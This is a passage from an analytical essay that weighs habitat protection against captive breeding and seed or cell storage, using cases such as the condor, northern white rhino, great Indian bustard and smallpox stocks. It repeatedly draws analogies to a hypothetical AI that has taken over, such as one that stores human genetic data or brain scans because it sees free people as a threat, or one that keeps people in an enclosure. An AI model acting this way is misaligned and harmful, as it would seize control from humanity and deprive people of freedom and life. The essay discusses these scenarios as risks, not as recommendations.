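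Five studies are weak evidence for a global claim. Balmford and colleagues estimate that the benefits of their reserve network would be a hundred times its costs. That estimate applies the five results to habitats that nobody had studied in this way, and it relies on an earlier valuation of the world's ecosystems that several economists had criticised. They argue that the inputs would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to overturn the conclusion. Even if the hundredfold figure is wrong, the simpler point about who gains can still hold. The shrimp farmer clears the mangrove because shrimp farming is profitable, and a cheap way to store mangrove seed would not change that.

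### World totals, and what the treaty asks for

The $6.5 billion figure dates from the turn of the century. Reserves have expanded considerably since then, especially at sea, so the spending and coverage figures are both out of date, but they still give a sense of how the two approaches compare in scale. To match that reserve budget, the world's 850 or so gene banks would have had to spend an average of more than $7.6 million a year each. A few of the largest may come close to that, but banks that need a grant to ship seeds to Svalbard spend far less.

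Zoos complicate the comparison because their budgets are large and mostly pay for showing animals to visitors. Staerk and colleagues found from the records of 481 EU zoos and aquariums that they kept 417 of the 847 land vertebrate species that live in the EU (49%), and 60 of the 153 species that are threatened or extinct there (39%). But only 44 of the 847 species (about 5%) were in any ex situ conservation programme, and only 19 of those were threatened. Most species in a zoo are there for reasons other than conservation. A city that pays for a zoo would probably have wanted one regardless of conservation, so it usually hasn't chosen captivity over habitat for the animals in it.

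The threatened species also have small zoo populations. EU zoos held between one and 1,564 animals per species, with a median of 85, and threatened species had no larger populations than the others. If Europe had decided to keep its endangered animals in zoos, one would expect those species to get more room than common ones.

The Convention on Biological Diversity puts habitat first. Under Article 8, governments should set up protected areas, restore damaged ecosystems and help threatened species recover in their natural surroundings. Article 9 covers ex situ measures, which are meant to complement this work. Countries should take these measures preferably where the species comes from, work towards returning threatened species to their habitats, and control collecting so that it doesn't endanger the wild population. Svalbard is far from where its crops are grown, but it fits Article 9 fairly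 well because its depositors keep the originals.

### The 277 European species

Staerk and colleagues examined 277 EU species at risk and found that captive breeding was the best additional investment for about 60% of them, while more habitat protection alone was best for between 2% and 22%. The study's method explains most of this apparent expert support for captivity.

The model compares four options for each species: protect more habitat, breed more animals in captivity, do both or do neither. For each option, it estimates the species' chance of surviving for 100 years in the wild and in captivity. The wild estimate starts from the Red List category, which gives an endangered species a 66.7% chance of dying out, and adds a 30% risk if the species is highly vulnerable to climate change. Protecting more habitat reduces these risks only if reserves don't yet cover the target share of the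 species' range. The captive estimate depends on how many of the animals EU zoos already have, up to 100, and on how much experience anyone has of keeping the species or a close relative.

Staerk and colleagues then give each outcome a value. Survival in the wild counts as 1, with or without a captive population, survival only in captivity as 0.1, and extinction as 0. These values are judgements, and they matter a great deal.

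For example, suppose a lizard species is endangered but not especially vulnerable to climate change, 40% of its target area is protected, and zoos hold 50 lizards. Protecting the rest of the target area raises the species' chance of surviving in the wild from about 33% to 73%, which adds about 0.38 to the expected value. Breeding more in zoos raises its chance of surviving there from 50% to 60%, which adds about 0.007, mainly because survival in a zoo is given so little value. Protecting habitat is better value unless captive breeding costs less than 1/57 as much. If survival in captivity were valued as highly as survival in the wild, captive breeding would be better value if it cost less than a third as much as protecting habitat.

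If all of the target area is already protected, further habitat protection adds nothing in the model, so captive breeding scores higher, at 0.007. The target area was already fully protected for 217 of the 277 species. For them, the only remaining question was whether zoos already had enough animals.

| Recommended investment | Ignoring cost | Counting cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captive breeding only | 168 | 167 |
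| Habitat protection only | 5 | 60 |
| Both | 55 | 0 |
| No further action | 49 | 50 |

When Staerk and colleagues ignored cost, the best option in their model for all 60 species that still lacked habitat was more habitat, usually with captive breeding as well. When they ranked options by benefit per euro, the best option was habitat alone for all 60, including the seven mammals. The combined option dropped out largely because combining two projects rarely gives a better ratio than the better project alone, but that doesn't explain why habitat ranked above captive breeding.

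The model also lowers the cost of habitat protection per species by dividing the cost of a reserve among the species that share it, which is fair because one reserve can serve many. Managing 100 square kilometres for a century would cost about €59 million, excluding the purchase of the land. If a species shared half of that area with a second species and a quarter with a third, the model would assign it 1/1.75 of the total, or about €33 million. The model doesn't divide the cost of captive breeding this way, because species such as frogs and bats can't share an enclosure.

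The study has serious limits. Meeting a target for protected area doesn't make a species safe, because reserves can be badly managed and their animals can still suffer from disease, invasive species or disturbance. Hiring more wardens or removing rats might help some of the 217 species more than zoos would, but the model doesn't include those options. A recommendation also doesn't show how large the benefit is, and in the lizard's case it was tiny. The advice for up to 73% of the species changed with a single value judgement about how much to value survival both in captivity and in the wild compared with survival in the wild alone. The target of 100 captive animals is also disputable, since suggestions in the literature range from 50 to 5,000.

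The Red List recommends captive breeding for only 11 of the species, compared with 167 or 168 in the model. Staerk and several co-authors are affiliated with Species360, which runs the database that zoos use for their records, so they are well placed to see what zoos could contribute but may be inclined to favour zoo programmes. They state, however, that protecting species in their natural habitat remains the primary goal and that breeding every recommended species in captivity may not be feasible.

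The most telling figures on whether societies buy storage in place of habitat describe Europe before any advice. Habitat targets for at-risk species had been met in 78% of cases, while 5% of all the EU's land vertebrates were in an ex situ programme. The two percentages cover different groups of species, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Europe had drawn boundaries on a map, which is the easier part of habitat protection, and had done little captive breeding for conservation.

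### What people spend, and what would be enough

Societies typically protect some habitat, but not enough, and do ex situ work on a much smaller scale. Neither the spending nor the law supports the first claim, that societies often buy storage in place of habitat. An agency may still have made that choice for a particular species, and spending totals can't rule that out.

In 2002 the world was spending $6.5 billion a year on reserves, about a seventh of the $45 billion a year that Balmford and colleagues thought an effective network would cost. Five of the six kinds of habitat that they could measure had shrunk or lost wildlife since 1992, and the average loss across all six was about 1.2% a year. That decline doesn't show that people had given up on habitat and were relying on freezers, because freezers cost too little to have absorbed more than a very small part of the missing $38.5 billion.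 Governments were meanwhile spending at least $950 billion a year on subsidies that Balmford and colleagues class as harmful to both the economy and nature, and less than 5% of that would have paid for the whole network.

World output in 2000 was a little over $30 trillion, so reserves received about two ten-thousandths of it. By this measure, humanity's preference for wild nature was about as weak as the preference for humans of the AI in the earlier example, which spent a ten-thousandth of its resources on them. The network that Balmford and colleagues wanted would have taken a little over a thousandth of world output. Because their preference was weak and full protection was expensive, people protected part of the habitat and gave up much of the rest. By Greenblatt's estimate, keeping the Earth would take a much smaller share of an AI's resources, so an AI with the same weak preference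 could protect all of it.

The second claim, that people choose storage because it is cheap, has more support for seeds than for animals. Svalbard would probably not exist if it cost as much as a national park system. But low cost only made the vault possible, and the reasons Norwegian officials recorded for having it are mixed. Stortinget's committee mentions the world's plant diversity but also calls the vault a prestige project whose upkeep matters for Norway's reputation abroad. Its paper notes that officials were asking the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that sets the rules for counting aid, whether part of the repair bill could count as development aid. The Norwegian government's Svalbard budget for 2020 adds that the vault has made the archipelago better known and given visitors another attraction. The committee's paper doesn't compare the vault with paying farmers to keep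 growing old varieties, a comparison one would expect if the vault were a cheap replacement for them.

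## Case histories: last resort or substitute for habitat

To judge whether people chose captivity over habitat for a species, one needs to know who decided to take the animals into captivity, how many remained, what protection they could have had in the wild, and what happened next.

Conservationists usually describe captivity as something people try late. Conde, Colchero and colleagues (2013), in *Zoos through the Lens of the IUCN Red List*, write that captive programmes normally begin only once a population has fallen below 20 animals, because people treat them as a last resort. They didn't measure this, and their only example is the whooping crane, so the figure of 20 is a rule of thumb from the paper's introduction. It roughly fits some of the famous cases but doesn't fit one of them at all. The study measured which species 837 zoos held in 2011. Only two of 59 taxonomic orders had more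 threatened species in those zoos than a random choice of species would have given.

### The last wild condors

About 22 California condors were alive in 1982. Some of their habitat, the Sespe Condor Sanctuary in the mountains north of Los Angeles, had been protected since 1947. But condors fly long distances to find carcasses, and they were dying outside the sanctuary. One cause, which biologists were only starting to recognise, was lead from hunters' bullets in the carcasses the birds ate.

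At first, the US Fish and Wildlife Service took condor eggs and some young birds to zoos and left other condors free. Then six of the fifteen remaining wild birds disappeared in the winter of 1984–85, leaving only one breeding pair. At the end of 1985 the Service decided to catch every wild condor. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group that had worked on the programme, sued to stop it. Audubon argued that released birds would need wild ones to learn from, and that an empty range would be harder to defend against developers. A district court sided with Audubon in early 1986, but an appeals court reversed the decision that summer. Trappers caught the last wild condor in April 1987, bringing the total in captivity to 27.

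Some opponents went further than Audubon. David Brower, the founder of Friends of the Earth, held that flesh and feathers are only a small part of a condor and the rest is the place where it lives, which would mean that a condor in a zoo has already lost most of what makes it a condor.

The government still bought land for the condors, including a large ranch that had featured in the dispute, and zoos began releasing birds in 1992. More than 500 condors are alive today, over half of them in the wild. Lead still kills them, and California didn't ban lead ammunition for hunting in their range until 2008, or statewide until 2019. In 1985 a ban was the protection the birds most needed, but no agency was close to imposing one. With so few birds left, waiting for a ban would probably have meant losing them all, so captive breeding looks like a last resort in this case.

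### A deer that nobody was trying to conserve

Père David's deer had vanished from the wild long before anyone tried to save it. The last herd lived in the Chinese emperor's walled hunting park south of Beijing. European zoos got a few animals after the French missionary Armand David described the species in the 1860s. A flood broke the park wall in 1895, and hungry people ate many of the deer that escaped. Soldiers killed most of the others during the Boxer uprising of 1900. The Duke of Bedford then gathered 18 deer from European zoos on his estate in England, and some of their descendants went back to China in 1985.

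The duke had no wild herd to protect, so he wasn't substituting captivity for habitat. The emperors wanted deer to hunt, not to conserve, and the species outlived its wild population because of that.

### Protection that existed on paper

The vaquita, a small porpoise in Mexico's Gulf of California, drowns in gillnets. Many of the nets are for totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder sells for high prices in China. Mexico created a refuge in 2005 and banned most gillnets from the area in 2015, but poachers kept setting them. By 2016 only about 30 vaquitas remained.

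In October 2017 the Mexican government and an international team of scientists tried to move some of the surviving vaquitas into sea pens, using trained US Navy dolphins to find them. The team caught a young female but released her because she showed signs of stress. They then caught an adult female, who died within hours, and the scientists ended the attempt. Recent surveys have found only about ten animals. Apart from fishing nets, there was little wrong with the vaquita's habitat. Robinson, Kyriazis and colleagues (2022) concluded from the animals' genomes that the species could probably still recover if the nets were removed.

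Whether habitat protection was available here depends on whose choice we are judging. The scientists had no power over the poachers, so for them captivity was a last resort. The Mexican government had a navy and could have done more to remove the nets. Many last resorts become necessary because someone with more power failed to act earlier. An AI that had taken over could not blame anyone more powerful. If its own industry were making the Earth unlivable, keeping humans in an enclosure would still be a substitute for protecting their habitat.

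Officials turned down captivity for the northern white rhino. By early 2005 the last known wild ones lived in Garamba National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Surveyors there had seen 30 in April 2003 but only four at the end of 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congo to Evacuate 5 Rare Rhinos*. Ten more lived in captivity and were not breeding. Congo's government approved moving five rhinos to a sanctuary in Kenya. IUCN's *Reprieve planned for Garamba's rhinos* describes the move as half of a plan that also included better protection for the park. Kes Hillman Smith, who ran monitoring at Garamba, told the newspaper that everyone there had opposed moving the rhinos but it had become necessary because the poachers were winning.

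Later that year the government decided against the move. It hired a private foundation, African Parks, to run Garamba, and the IUCN's rhino specialists supported this as probably the best immediate option. Save the Rhino's *South African white rhinos relocated to Garamba National Park* recounts that a 2008 survey concluded the park's last northern white rhinos were dead. Moving five of them might not have saved the subspecies, given how badly the captive ones bred. But a society that habitually substituted captivity for habitat would hardly have cancelled a captive plan it had already approved.

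In 2009 a Czech zoo sent four of its northern white rhinos to Kenya, hoping they would breed better in Africa. They mated, but neither female became pregnant, and the two males died in 2014 and 2018, according to Ekolist.cz's *Vědci vytvořili další embryo ohrožených nosorožců, mají dvě náhradní matky*. Only the females, Najin and Fatu, are still alive. Since 2019 a research consortium called BioRescue has been making embryos from Fatu's eggs and the frozen sperm of dead males. Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) reports 39 embryos and six transfers into southern white rhinos as of April 2026, with no lasting pregnancy.

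The method can start a pregnancy. The Max Delbrück Center's *The first successful transfer of a rhino embryo* describes how the team transferred two southern white rhino embryos to a surrogate named Curra in September 2023. She became pregnant but died of an infection linked to flooding. The team has since added two more surrogates, and notes that human IVF took more than 100 attempts to succeed. Meanwhile, African Parks has returned white rhinos to Garamba by bringing in 16 southern ones from South Africa.

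### Ark or park

The great Indian bustard is a ground-living bird of dry grassland that can weigh 15 kilograms. Its numbers fell from an estimated 1,260 in 1969 to between 100 and 300 by about 2010, because of farming, hunting and collisions with power lines. India's government then announced a captive-breeding programme, although it had not taken some important steps to protect the birds where they lived. In *Ark or park*, Dolman, Collar and colleagues (2015) asked whether captive breeding would do better than leaving the eggs in their nests. They knew of no earlier study that had made this comparison before a breeding programme began.

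Dolman and colleagues' model follows individual birds for 50 years. Each year it draws at random whether each female breeds, whether each egg hatches and whether each bird survives, since a small population can die out through bad luck alone. In one scenario, staff collect five or ten wild eggs a year for five years, rear the chicks and breed from them. They release young birds only when the captive flock has at least 20 adult females. In the other scenario, the same eggs stay in the wild. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times and counted the adult females in the wild.

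Nobody had yet bred this species in captivity, so the model used figures from programmes for other large bustards. Their results varied so much that it had to include several standards of care. It also included a learning period, when staff lose more birds, and random setbacks such as disease or a predator getting into a cage.

| Standard of care | Captive flocks that die out within 50 years | Programmes that never release a female |
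| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere in the range seen at real programmes | 73–88% | 91–96% |
| Above average | 23–51% | 53–73% |
| Best possible | 3–17% | 8–28% |

The lower figures are for ten eggs a year and the higher ones for five. With below-average care, every flock died out.

Whether bustards persisted in the wild depended on how well they were protected there. Dolman and colleagues assumed that only 10% to 30% of wild chicks survived their first year, and that good protection, phased in over ten years, would raise this to between 40% and 60%. With good protection, eggs left in the wild produced more free adult females than even the best breeding programme until about year 35. Without it, the birds from those eggs eventually died out, and the best breeding programmes could keep a few bustards in the wild only by continuing to release more. Captive breeding was therefore worth doing only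 if the habitat was protected, so its cost would be added to the cost of protection.

Dolman and colleagues told the Indian government that only "serious immediate investment" in habitat could secure the species. Their model supports this if the government would make the investment, but it doesn't test whether protection works, because they assumed that enough chicks would survive under good protection for the wild population to sustain itself. An official who expected the power lines to stay might reasonably have wanted a captive flock anyway. Garnett and co-authors seriously considered one for the Bengal florican, a smaller bustard whose South-east Asian subspecies they expected to die out in the wild. Their model gave captive breeding a high chance of establishing a flock if breeders followed the best international practice.

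Some other assumptions in *Ark or park* favour captivity. In the model, released birds that survive their first year do as well as wild ones, and the captive flock suffers no inbreeding and loses no learned behaviour. One member of the team worked at a bird-breeding centre in Abu Dhabi, so the team wasn't opposed to captive breeding on principle.

### What India did

India went ahead with captive breeding, and Rajasthan opened the first centre in 2018. Staff began collecting wild eggs in 2019 and had taken 42 by April 2025, according to Mongabay's *Captive raised chicks offer hope for extremely rare great Indian bustard* (2025). That is six or seven a year, within the range that Dolman and colleagues had modelled.

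The captive flock has done far better than the model predicted. National Geographic's *Indian scientists are saving a rare bird* reports 25 founding females and 20 males, with 95% of eggs hatching in captivity. In the model, the best programmes hatched at most 78% of captive-laid eggs and took 20 to 30 years to reach an average of 20 breeding-age females. The hatching figure comes from Sutirtha Dutta, the programme's lead scientist, who has an interest in its success, but the flock's size supports his account. By October 2026 the two centres held 98 bustards, and 29 chicks had hatched in captivity that year, according to The Indian Express' *Two captive-bred great Indian bustards released in Rajasthan national park* (2026).

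The first releases came that month, and a desert fox killed one of the first four birds within days. Menon (2026), in *Two losses this year, but authorities say great Indian bustard's rewilding is on track*, reports that scientists expect about 30% of released birds to survive, the top of the range in the model. Staff also moved a fertilised egg from a breeding centre to Gujarat, where a wild female hatched it in March, but the chick disappeared in April. These are too few birds to judge the programme by. A Saudi programme for the houbara, a smaller bustard, lost all five birds in its first batch and still ended with a self-sustaining population of 300 to 400, according to The Indian Express's *Project Great Indian Bustard shrugs off one lost bird, next batch to be released soon*.

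Progress on habitat has been much less steady. In 2021 India's Supreme Court banned new overhead power lines across 99,000 square kilometres of bustard country, but later cut the area to about 14,000, according to Hindustan Times' *From the edge of extinction*. Mongabay's *After decade long wait great Indian bustard hatches in Gujarat* (2026) reports that power lines kill an estimated 18 bustards a year. That would be about one in eight wild birds. Rajasthan has fenced some 200 square kilometres of grassland in a national park, but critics question the quality of the restoration. Dau Lal Bohra, a member of an IUCN wildlife health group, told The Indian Express that the birds would have a better chance if habitat restoration had received as much attention as breeding.

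The official estimate of the wild population in July 2026 was 130 birds, give or take 21, compared with 128, give or take 19, in 2017–18, according to National Herald's *Rajasthan*. The margins are wide enough that the population could have risen or fallen. Still, collecting eggs doesn't seem to have made it collapse, and the captive flock is now a serious backup.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to using captivity as a substitute for habitat. More than a hundred birds were still in the wild, experts knew what they needed, and the government built up captive breeding faster than it protected the grassland. But cheap captive breeding doesn't seem to be why protection fell short. The Supreme Court loosened its ban mainly because of India's climate commitments and the difficulty of burying high-voltage lines. The government wanted solar and wind power from the same land, and probably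 would have wanted them just as much without the captive flock. The flock may have made the decision easier to accept. In 2025 Dutta told Mongabay, "At least now the species is not going to go extinct entirely." He was right to be pleased, but an official could use the same fact to justify building on the birds' habitat.

### When a backup becomes an excuse

In 1996, Noel Snyder, a biologist who had worked on the condor, and his colleagues argued in *Limitations of Captive Breeding in Endangered Species Recovery* that captive breeding can displace better methods, partly because a captive population gives people the false impression that a species is safe. They still accepted it as a last resort. Their warning is hard to test because officials who feel less urgency rarely write that down.

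In April 2025 the US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, whose department oversees most work under the Endangered Species Act, came close to doing so. The biotechnology company Colossal had announced the birth of three "dire wolves", which were grey wolves with 20 edits to their DNA, named after a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Burgum welcomed the news on social media. He wrote that de-extinction could help endangered species, complained that species almost never leave the endangered list, and credited innovation over regulation. Two days later he told his staff that people upset about losing a species could now pick a favourite and call Colossal.

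Ten days after the post, the two federal agencies that enforce the Act proposed to delete their definition of "harm". The Act forbids harming a listed animal, and the definition had long included destroying habitat in ways that kill or injure wildlife. In November 2025 the agencies proposed further changes, including one that would make it easier to exclude land from critical habitat designations.

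The evidence linking the cloned wolves to the deletion of the definition is weak, though the timing suggests a connection. The agencies justified the deletion as a better reading of the statute and didn't rely on the wolves. The administration also had economic reasons to want fewer limits on drilling, logging and building. De-extinction gave Burgum a more appealing way to defend a policy he had other reasons to support. That is still a kind of displacement, but it differs from the one in the gloomy argument about AI, where the agent cares about the species and picks storage because it takes fewer resources.

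Conservation biologists mostly rejected both the label and the reasoning. The IUCN's specialist group on wild dogs said the animals were neither dire wolves nor acceptable stand-ins for them, and that making them did not contribute to conservation. Others pointed out that a revived species needs somewhere to live, which is what the habitat rules protect. They also answered the complaint about the list by pointing out that about 99% of the species on it are still alive and that recovery often takes decades, so a species that stays on the list may be one the Act has saved.

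Burgum's remark shows how confidence in bringing something back can weaken the case for looking after it now. An AI that believed it could recreate humans from stored data at any time might see little reason to limit its industry for the sake of people already alive. Biologists have a strong reply for wolves because the technology can't yet do what Burgum implied, but that reply would be weaker against an AI with much better technology. The argument would then have to rest on what the AI would owe to the people alive now, whom a later copy of humanity would not replace.

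### How far chosen cases can be trusted

These species are famous partly because something dramatic happened to them. A list of celebrated captive programmes leaves out most of the species that people protected in their habitat. When a government protected a marsh early and the frogs did well, nobody wrote a history of the decision to leave them there. The list also leaves out most of the species for which people did nothing, such as a snail that died out before anyone noticed. Large animals, which are expensive to keep, are overrepresented.

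Each history also has only one outcome, so we can't know what would have happened if the last wild condor had been left free in 1987, or if five rhinos had been flown to Kenya in 2005. The models help a little, but the bustard model was badly wrong about the captive flock, at least over its first seven years.

Garamba shows that societies don't always take the captive option when it is available, and the bustard makes it hard to believe that captivity never competes with protection in the wild. But a handful of cases can't show how often societies pay for captivity or storage instead of habitat. To test that, researchers would have to choose captive programmes at random and find out what the founders of each could have done instead. None of the cases here is a clear example of people who could have protected the habitat but chose captivity because it was cheaper.

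### Smallpox

People wanted the smallpox virus to exist only in freezers. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories then destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over, until only two official stocks remained, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

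WHO's members planned to destroy these stocks too, first by the end of 1993 and later by 1999, but kept putting it off. Those who want to keep the virus say that scientists need it to test drugs, vaccines and diagnostic kits in case smallpox returns. Opponents say that the main work is done and that an accident could start an epidemic, and affection for the virus plays almost no part in either side's case.

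People who could have left smallpox in the wild chose to keep it only in storage. Under the earlier rule, smallpox in the wild has a negative V for nearly everyone, so they would reject it however little it cost. Low cost doesn't explain the choice, because ending smallpox in the wild took a worldwide vaccination campaign that cost far more than the freezers do.

The stocks have also become harder to get rid of permanently. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health near Washington, and some of the virus could still grow. Scientists have published the smallpox genome, and a Canadian team has built the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. Even if every vial were destroyed, someone might make the virus again from the published genome.

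An AI might treat humans similarly. If it valued information about people, or expected to need them for some test, but saw free people as a threat to its plans, it could keep genetic data or brain scans and leave no one at large. Its reason for choosing storage would be the threat rather than the resources saved, so it would not change its mind if preserving the Earth took fewer resources.

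## What survives storage and captivity, and what is lost

California condors and Père David's deer are alive today because people kept some of them in captivity. It is hard to say how many other species conservation has saved, because that depends on what would have happened without it. In 2020, Friederike Bolam and colleagues used expert judgments to estimate that 28 to 48 bird and mammal species would have died out between 1993 and 2020 without conservation (cited in Smith, Abeli and colleagues, *Extinct in the Wild*, 2023). *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* gives the same result as a rate, saying that extinctions would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as frequent, and calls it almost certainly too low because the experts counted only clear cases. Zoos or other collections helped 29 of the 48 species, often alongside measures such as removing introduced predators.

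Estimates of how many extinctions conservation has prevented vary widely. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) credits the Act with preventing about 291 extinctions since 1973. All four researchers work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which brings lawsuits under the Act. Their figure covers everything the Act does and doesn't separate out the effect of captive breeding.

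Zoos also often say that captive breeding played a major role for 13 of the 68 species whose Red List status improved. The 68 comes from a 2010 study of the world's vertebrates led by Michael Hoffmann. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* explains that the study found 928 genuine changes of category between 1980 and 2008, of which 68 were improvements, all but four of them due to conservation. The source of the 13 is less clear. Conde, Flesness and colleagues (2011), in *An Emerging Role of Zoos to Conserve Biodiversity*, cite Hoffmann's study for 17 species, but Conde (2011) gives 13 in a zoo magazine the same year, as does later work by the same group. Gilbert (2017) reads the original as one quarter, which would be 17. The two counts may reflect different views of how large a role counts as major. Captive breeding mattered for a fifth to a quarter of the improvements, but the other 860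 changes were for the worse.

Even species close to extinction are usually not taken into captivity. *Inevitable fates?* covers 141 bird and mammal species that had fewer than 50 individuals in the wild at some point since 1950. People took 33 of these species into ex situ care and protected land for 51.

### Two recoveries from storage

The Svalbard vault's only large test came when ICARDA, a research centre, lost its gene bank near Aleppo. ICARDA's staff kept packing seed during the war and got three more shipments out between 2012 and 2014. By then 83% of the collection had a copy in the vault. Growers in Lebanon and Morocco have since regrown more than 30,000 samples a year, and by September 2020 ICARDA had sent 81,007 fresh duplicates back to Svalbard. Its new collection then held 144,907 samples, compared with 141,052 in the old one, but that total includes new material, and the new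 banks had about a third fewer pea samples. The work is slow because each packet from Svalbard holds too few seeds to share with breeders. Rebuilding the whole collection will take until at least 2030.

The black-footed ferret is the best case for freezing animal cells. Biologists thought this North American predator of prairie dogs was extinct until a ranch dog near Meeteetse, Wyoming, brought one home in 1981. They later caught 18 ferrets, but only seven left lasting descendants. A female named Willa died in 1988 without adding to the breeding population, but the San Diego frozen zoo kept some of her cells.

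Scientists used those cells to produce three clones, one in 2020 and two in 2023. One of them, Antonia, mated with a captive male and raised two kits, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Advancements for Black-footed Ferret Conservation Continue with New Offspring from Cloned Ferret* (2024). The Service's *A New Generation Begins* reports that Antonia, another clone and Antonia's offspring produced 12 more kits in four litters in the summer of 2025. Two of the three clones have died. Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later* counts 15 ferrets with Willa's genes and calls Willa the population's eighth founder. Revive & Restore helped run the project, but its count is easy to check, since Antonia, her first two kits and the 12 from 2025 add up to 15.

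Cloning black-footed ferrets took more than frozen cells. Domestic ferrets supplied the eggs and carried the clones, and the clones had living black-footed ferrets to mate with. The northern white rhino, with two females left and no males, also has frozen cells but lacks most of the other things that cloning and breeding the ferrets required.

### How seeds deteriorate

A dry seed is alive, and it ages. An old rule of thumb for temperatures above freezing is that its storage life doubles with every 5 °C of cooling and doubles again with every percentage point of moisture it loses. Cooling seed from 25 °C to 5 °C would therefore make it last about sixteen times as long. At the temperatures gene banks use, some seed may last for hundreds of years.

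Under international standards, curators regrow a sample once germination falls below 85% of its starting level. Waiting longer is risky because the seeds that die first may differ genetically from the ones that last. Regrowing also changes a sample a little, because some plants set far more seed than others, a few fail, and wind or insects may bring in pollen from the next plot.

Other seeds can't be stored in an ordinary seed bank. An acorn or a fresh cacao seed dies if it dries out, and freezing it wet forms ice crystals that destroy its cells. In 2018, Wyse, Dickie and Willis estimated that 36% of critically endangered plant species and about a third of all tree species have seeds like this. People can grow these plants in gardens or freeze their embryos or shoot tips in liquid nitrogen, but freezing them this way takes much more skill than ordinary seed banking.

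For plants that are already extinct in the wild, the lack of banked seeds seems to be a bigger problem than seeds that can't survive drying. Smith and colleagues used a model to predict that 31 of 35 such species have seeds that tolerate drying, but dedicated seed banks reported holding only 11 of the 39 species that are extinct in the wild.

Even perfect storage only keeps a seed as it was when someone collected it. For the millet from Niger, 27 years changed flowering time by about a day, which a farmer could tolerate. Diseases can change faster than that. A wheat variety frozen in 1970 has not been exposed to any of the rust strains that have appeared since, so breeders may have to cross it with a newer variety before anyone can rely on it.

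### Inbreeding

Small captive populations lose genetic variation by chance. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so in a small group some variants fail to reach the next generation. The share of variation that a population can expect to keep each generation is

1 − 1/(2Ne).

Variation here means the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random from the population differ. Ne is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that contribute to the next generation. It is usually far below the head count, because some animals never breed and others have many young. Smith and colleagues cite an average ratio of Ne to head count of 0.26 for threatened animals in captivity.

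A population with an effective size (Ne) of 20 keeps 1 − 1/40, or 97.5%, of its heterozygosity each generation. After ten generations it has kept 0.975¹⁰, or 0.776, and lost about 22%. If the founders were unrelated, the average animal is then nearly as inbred as the offspring of a brother and sister.

| Ne | Head count at a ratio of 0.26 | Variation left after 10 generations | After 37 generations |
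| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 77 | 78% | 39% |
| 50 | 192 | 90% | 69% |
| 500 | 1,923 | 99% | 96% |

The last column is there because of the Socorro dove, a bird from a Mexican island. A collector took 17 of the doves to California in 1925, and the species has since spent about 37 generations in captivity.

The formula describes what happens after the founders arrive, and a poor set of founders makes the loss worse. Seven unrelated founders would carry about 93% of the wild population's variation by this measure, but they would have roughly an even chance of missing any particular variant that makes up 5% of the gene copies in the wild, and that variant could be the one that protects against the next disease. The seven ferrets were also close relatives, which is why Willa's cells were worth so much effort.

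Textbooks recommend starting a captive population with 30 to 50 founders. Smith and colleagues had founder numbers for 13 animal species that are now extinct in the wild, and eight of them had fewer than 30. At least seven of the plant species that are extinct in the wild each descend from a single individual. Of the animal species they could count, half had fewer than 500 individuals, and 80% had fewer than the 1,900 or so usually needed for an effective population size of 500.

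A species can sometimes recover from very few founders. European bison descend from 12 animals and have recovered enough for the Red List to class them as only Near Threatened. Père David's deer also came through a very small herd, and there are now more than 9,000 in China. Both species survived, however, so they don't show how often inbreeding drives a species with few founders to extinction.

Humans would probably lose less genetic variation in captivity than most zoo animals do. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and a managed population of around 2,000 people would keep nearly all its variation for that long if its effective size were about 500. If an AI kept only a hundred people, they would lose enough variation to cause real problems within a few centuries, unless the AI also stored sperm and eggs.

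### Adaptation to captivity

Captive populations also evolve, and traits that help animals in a tank or a pen may not help them in the wild. The clearest evidence comes from steelhead, a trout that hatches in rivers, grows up at sea and returns to spawn. Hatcheries on the American west coast breed steelhead and release the young to boost wild populations.

In a 2007 study, Araki, Cooper and Blouin compared two groups of steelhead from the Hood River in Oregon, both raised in the same hatchery. Fish in one group had two wild parents, while those in the other had one wild parent and one hatchery parent. The researchers used DNA to work out how many offspring each fish had after spawning in the river. Since both groups were raised the same way, the difference in offspring was probably inherited. They estimated that each generation in captivity reduced the fish's ability to reproduce in the wild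 by about 40%. Three generations at that rate would leave about a fifth of that ability, though they didn't follow the fish that far.

In a second study of the same river, Christie, Marine and colleagues (2012) measured success in the hatchery instead. Among parents spawned there under the same conditions, those that came from a hatchery had nearly twice as many returning adult offspring as wild parents. The wild parents that did best in the hatchery also produced the young that did worst in the river. So the hatchery was selecting for fish that were suited to it but less suited to the river.

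Steelhead are probably close to a worst case for genetic adaptation to captivity. A female lays thousands of eggs and most of the young die, so selection can be strong. Large mammals have few young, and keepers try hard to save all of them, so these mammals should adapt more slowly.

### Forgetting how to live outside

Young regent honeyeaters, endangered Australian songbirds, learn their song from older males. Crates and colleagues (2021) compared old recordings with the songs of the few hundred birds that remained in the wild. Of the males, 27% sang something different from the local norm, and 12% sang only the songs of other species, apparently because they had grown up without a male of their own species nearby. Males with odd songs were less likely to find a mate or to nest.

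The loss was also happening in the wild, so captivity didn't cause all of it. But the captive-bred birds, which were meant to rebuild the population, sang differently from every wild bird.

Condors had a similar problem. Some of the first released birds perched on power poles and approached people, and by 1994 they were behaving so badly that managers caught them all and started again the following year. Audubon's warning that released birds would need wild ones to learn from seems to have been right.

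### Going back

Reviews of reintroductions report very different success rates, partly because they define success differently. Griffith and colleagues (1989) surveyed releases of birds and mammals, Beck and colleagues (1994) looked at releases of captive-born animals, and Fischer and Lindenmayer (2000) reviewed the published literature. Godefroid and colleagues (2011) reviewed plant reintroductions.

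| Review | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Griffith and colleagues | A self-sustaining population | 46% for threatened and sensitive species, 86% for native game |
| Beck and colleagues | At least 500 animals living free without human support, or an analysis predicting that the population would sustain itself | 11% of 145 projects |
| Fischer and Lindenmayer | A self-sustaining population, as far as published reports showed | 26% succeeded, 27% failed, the rest were unclear |
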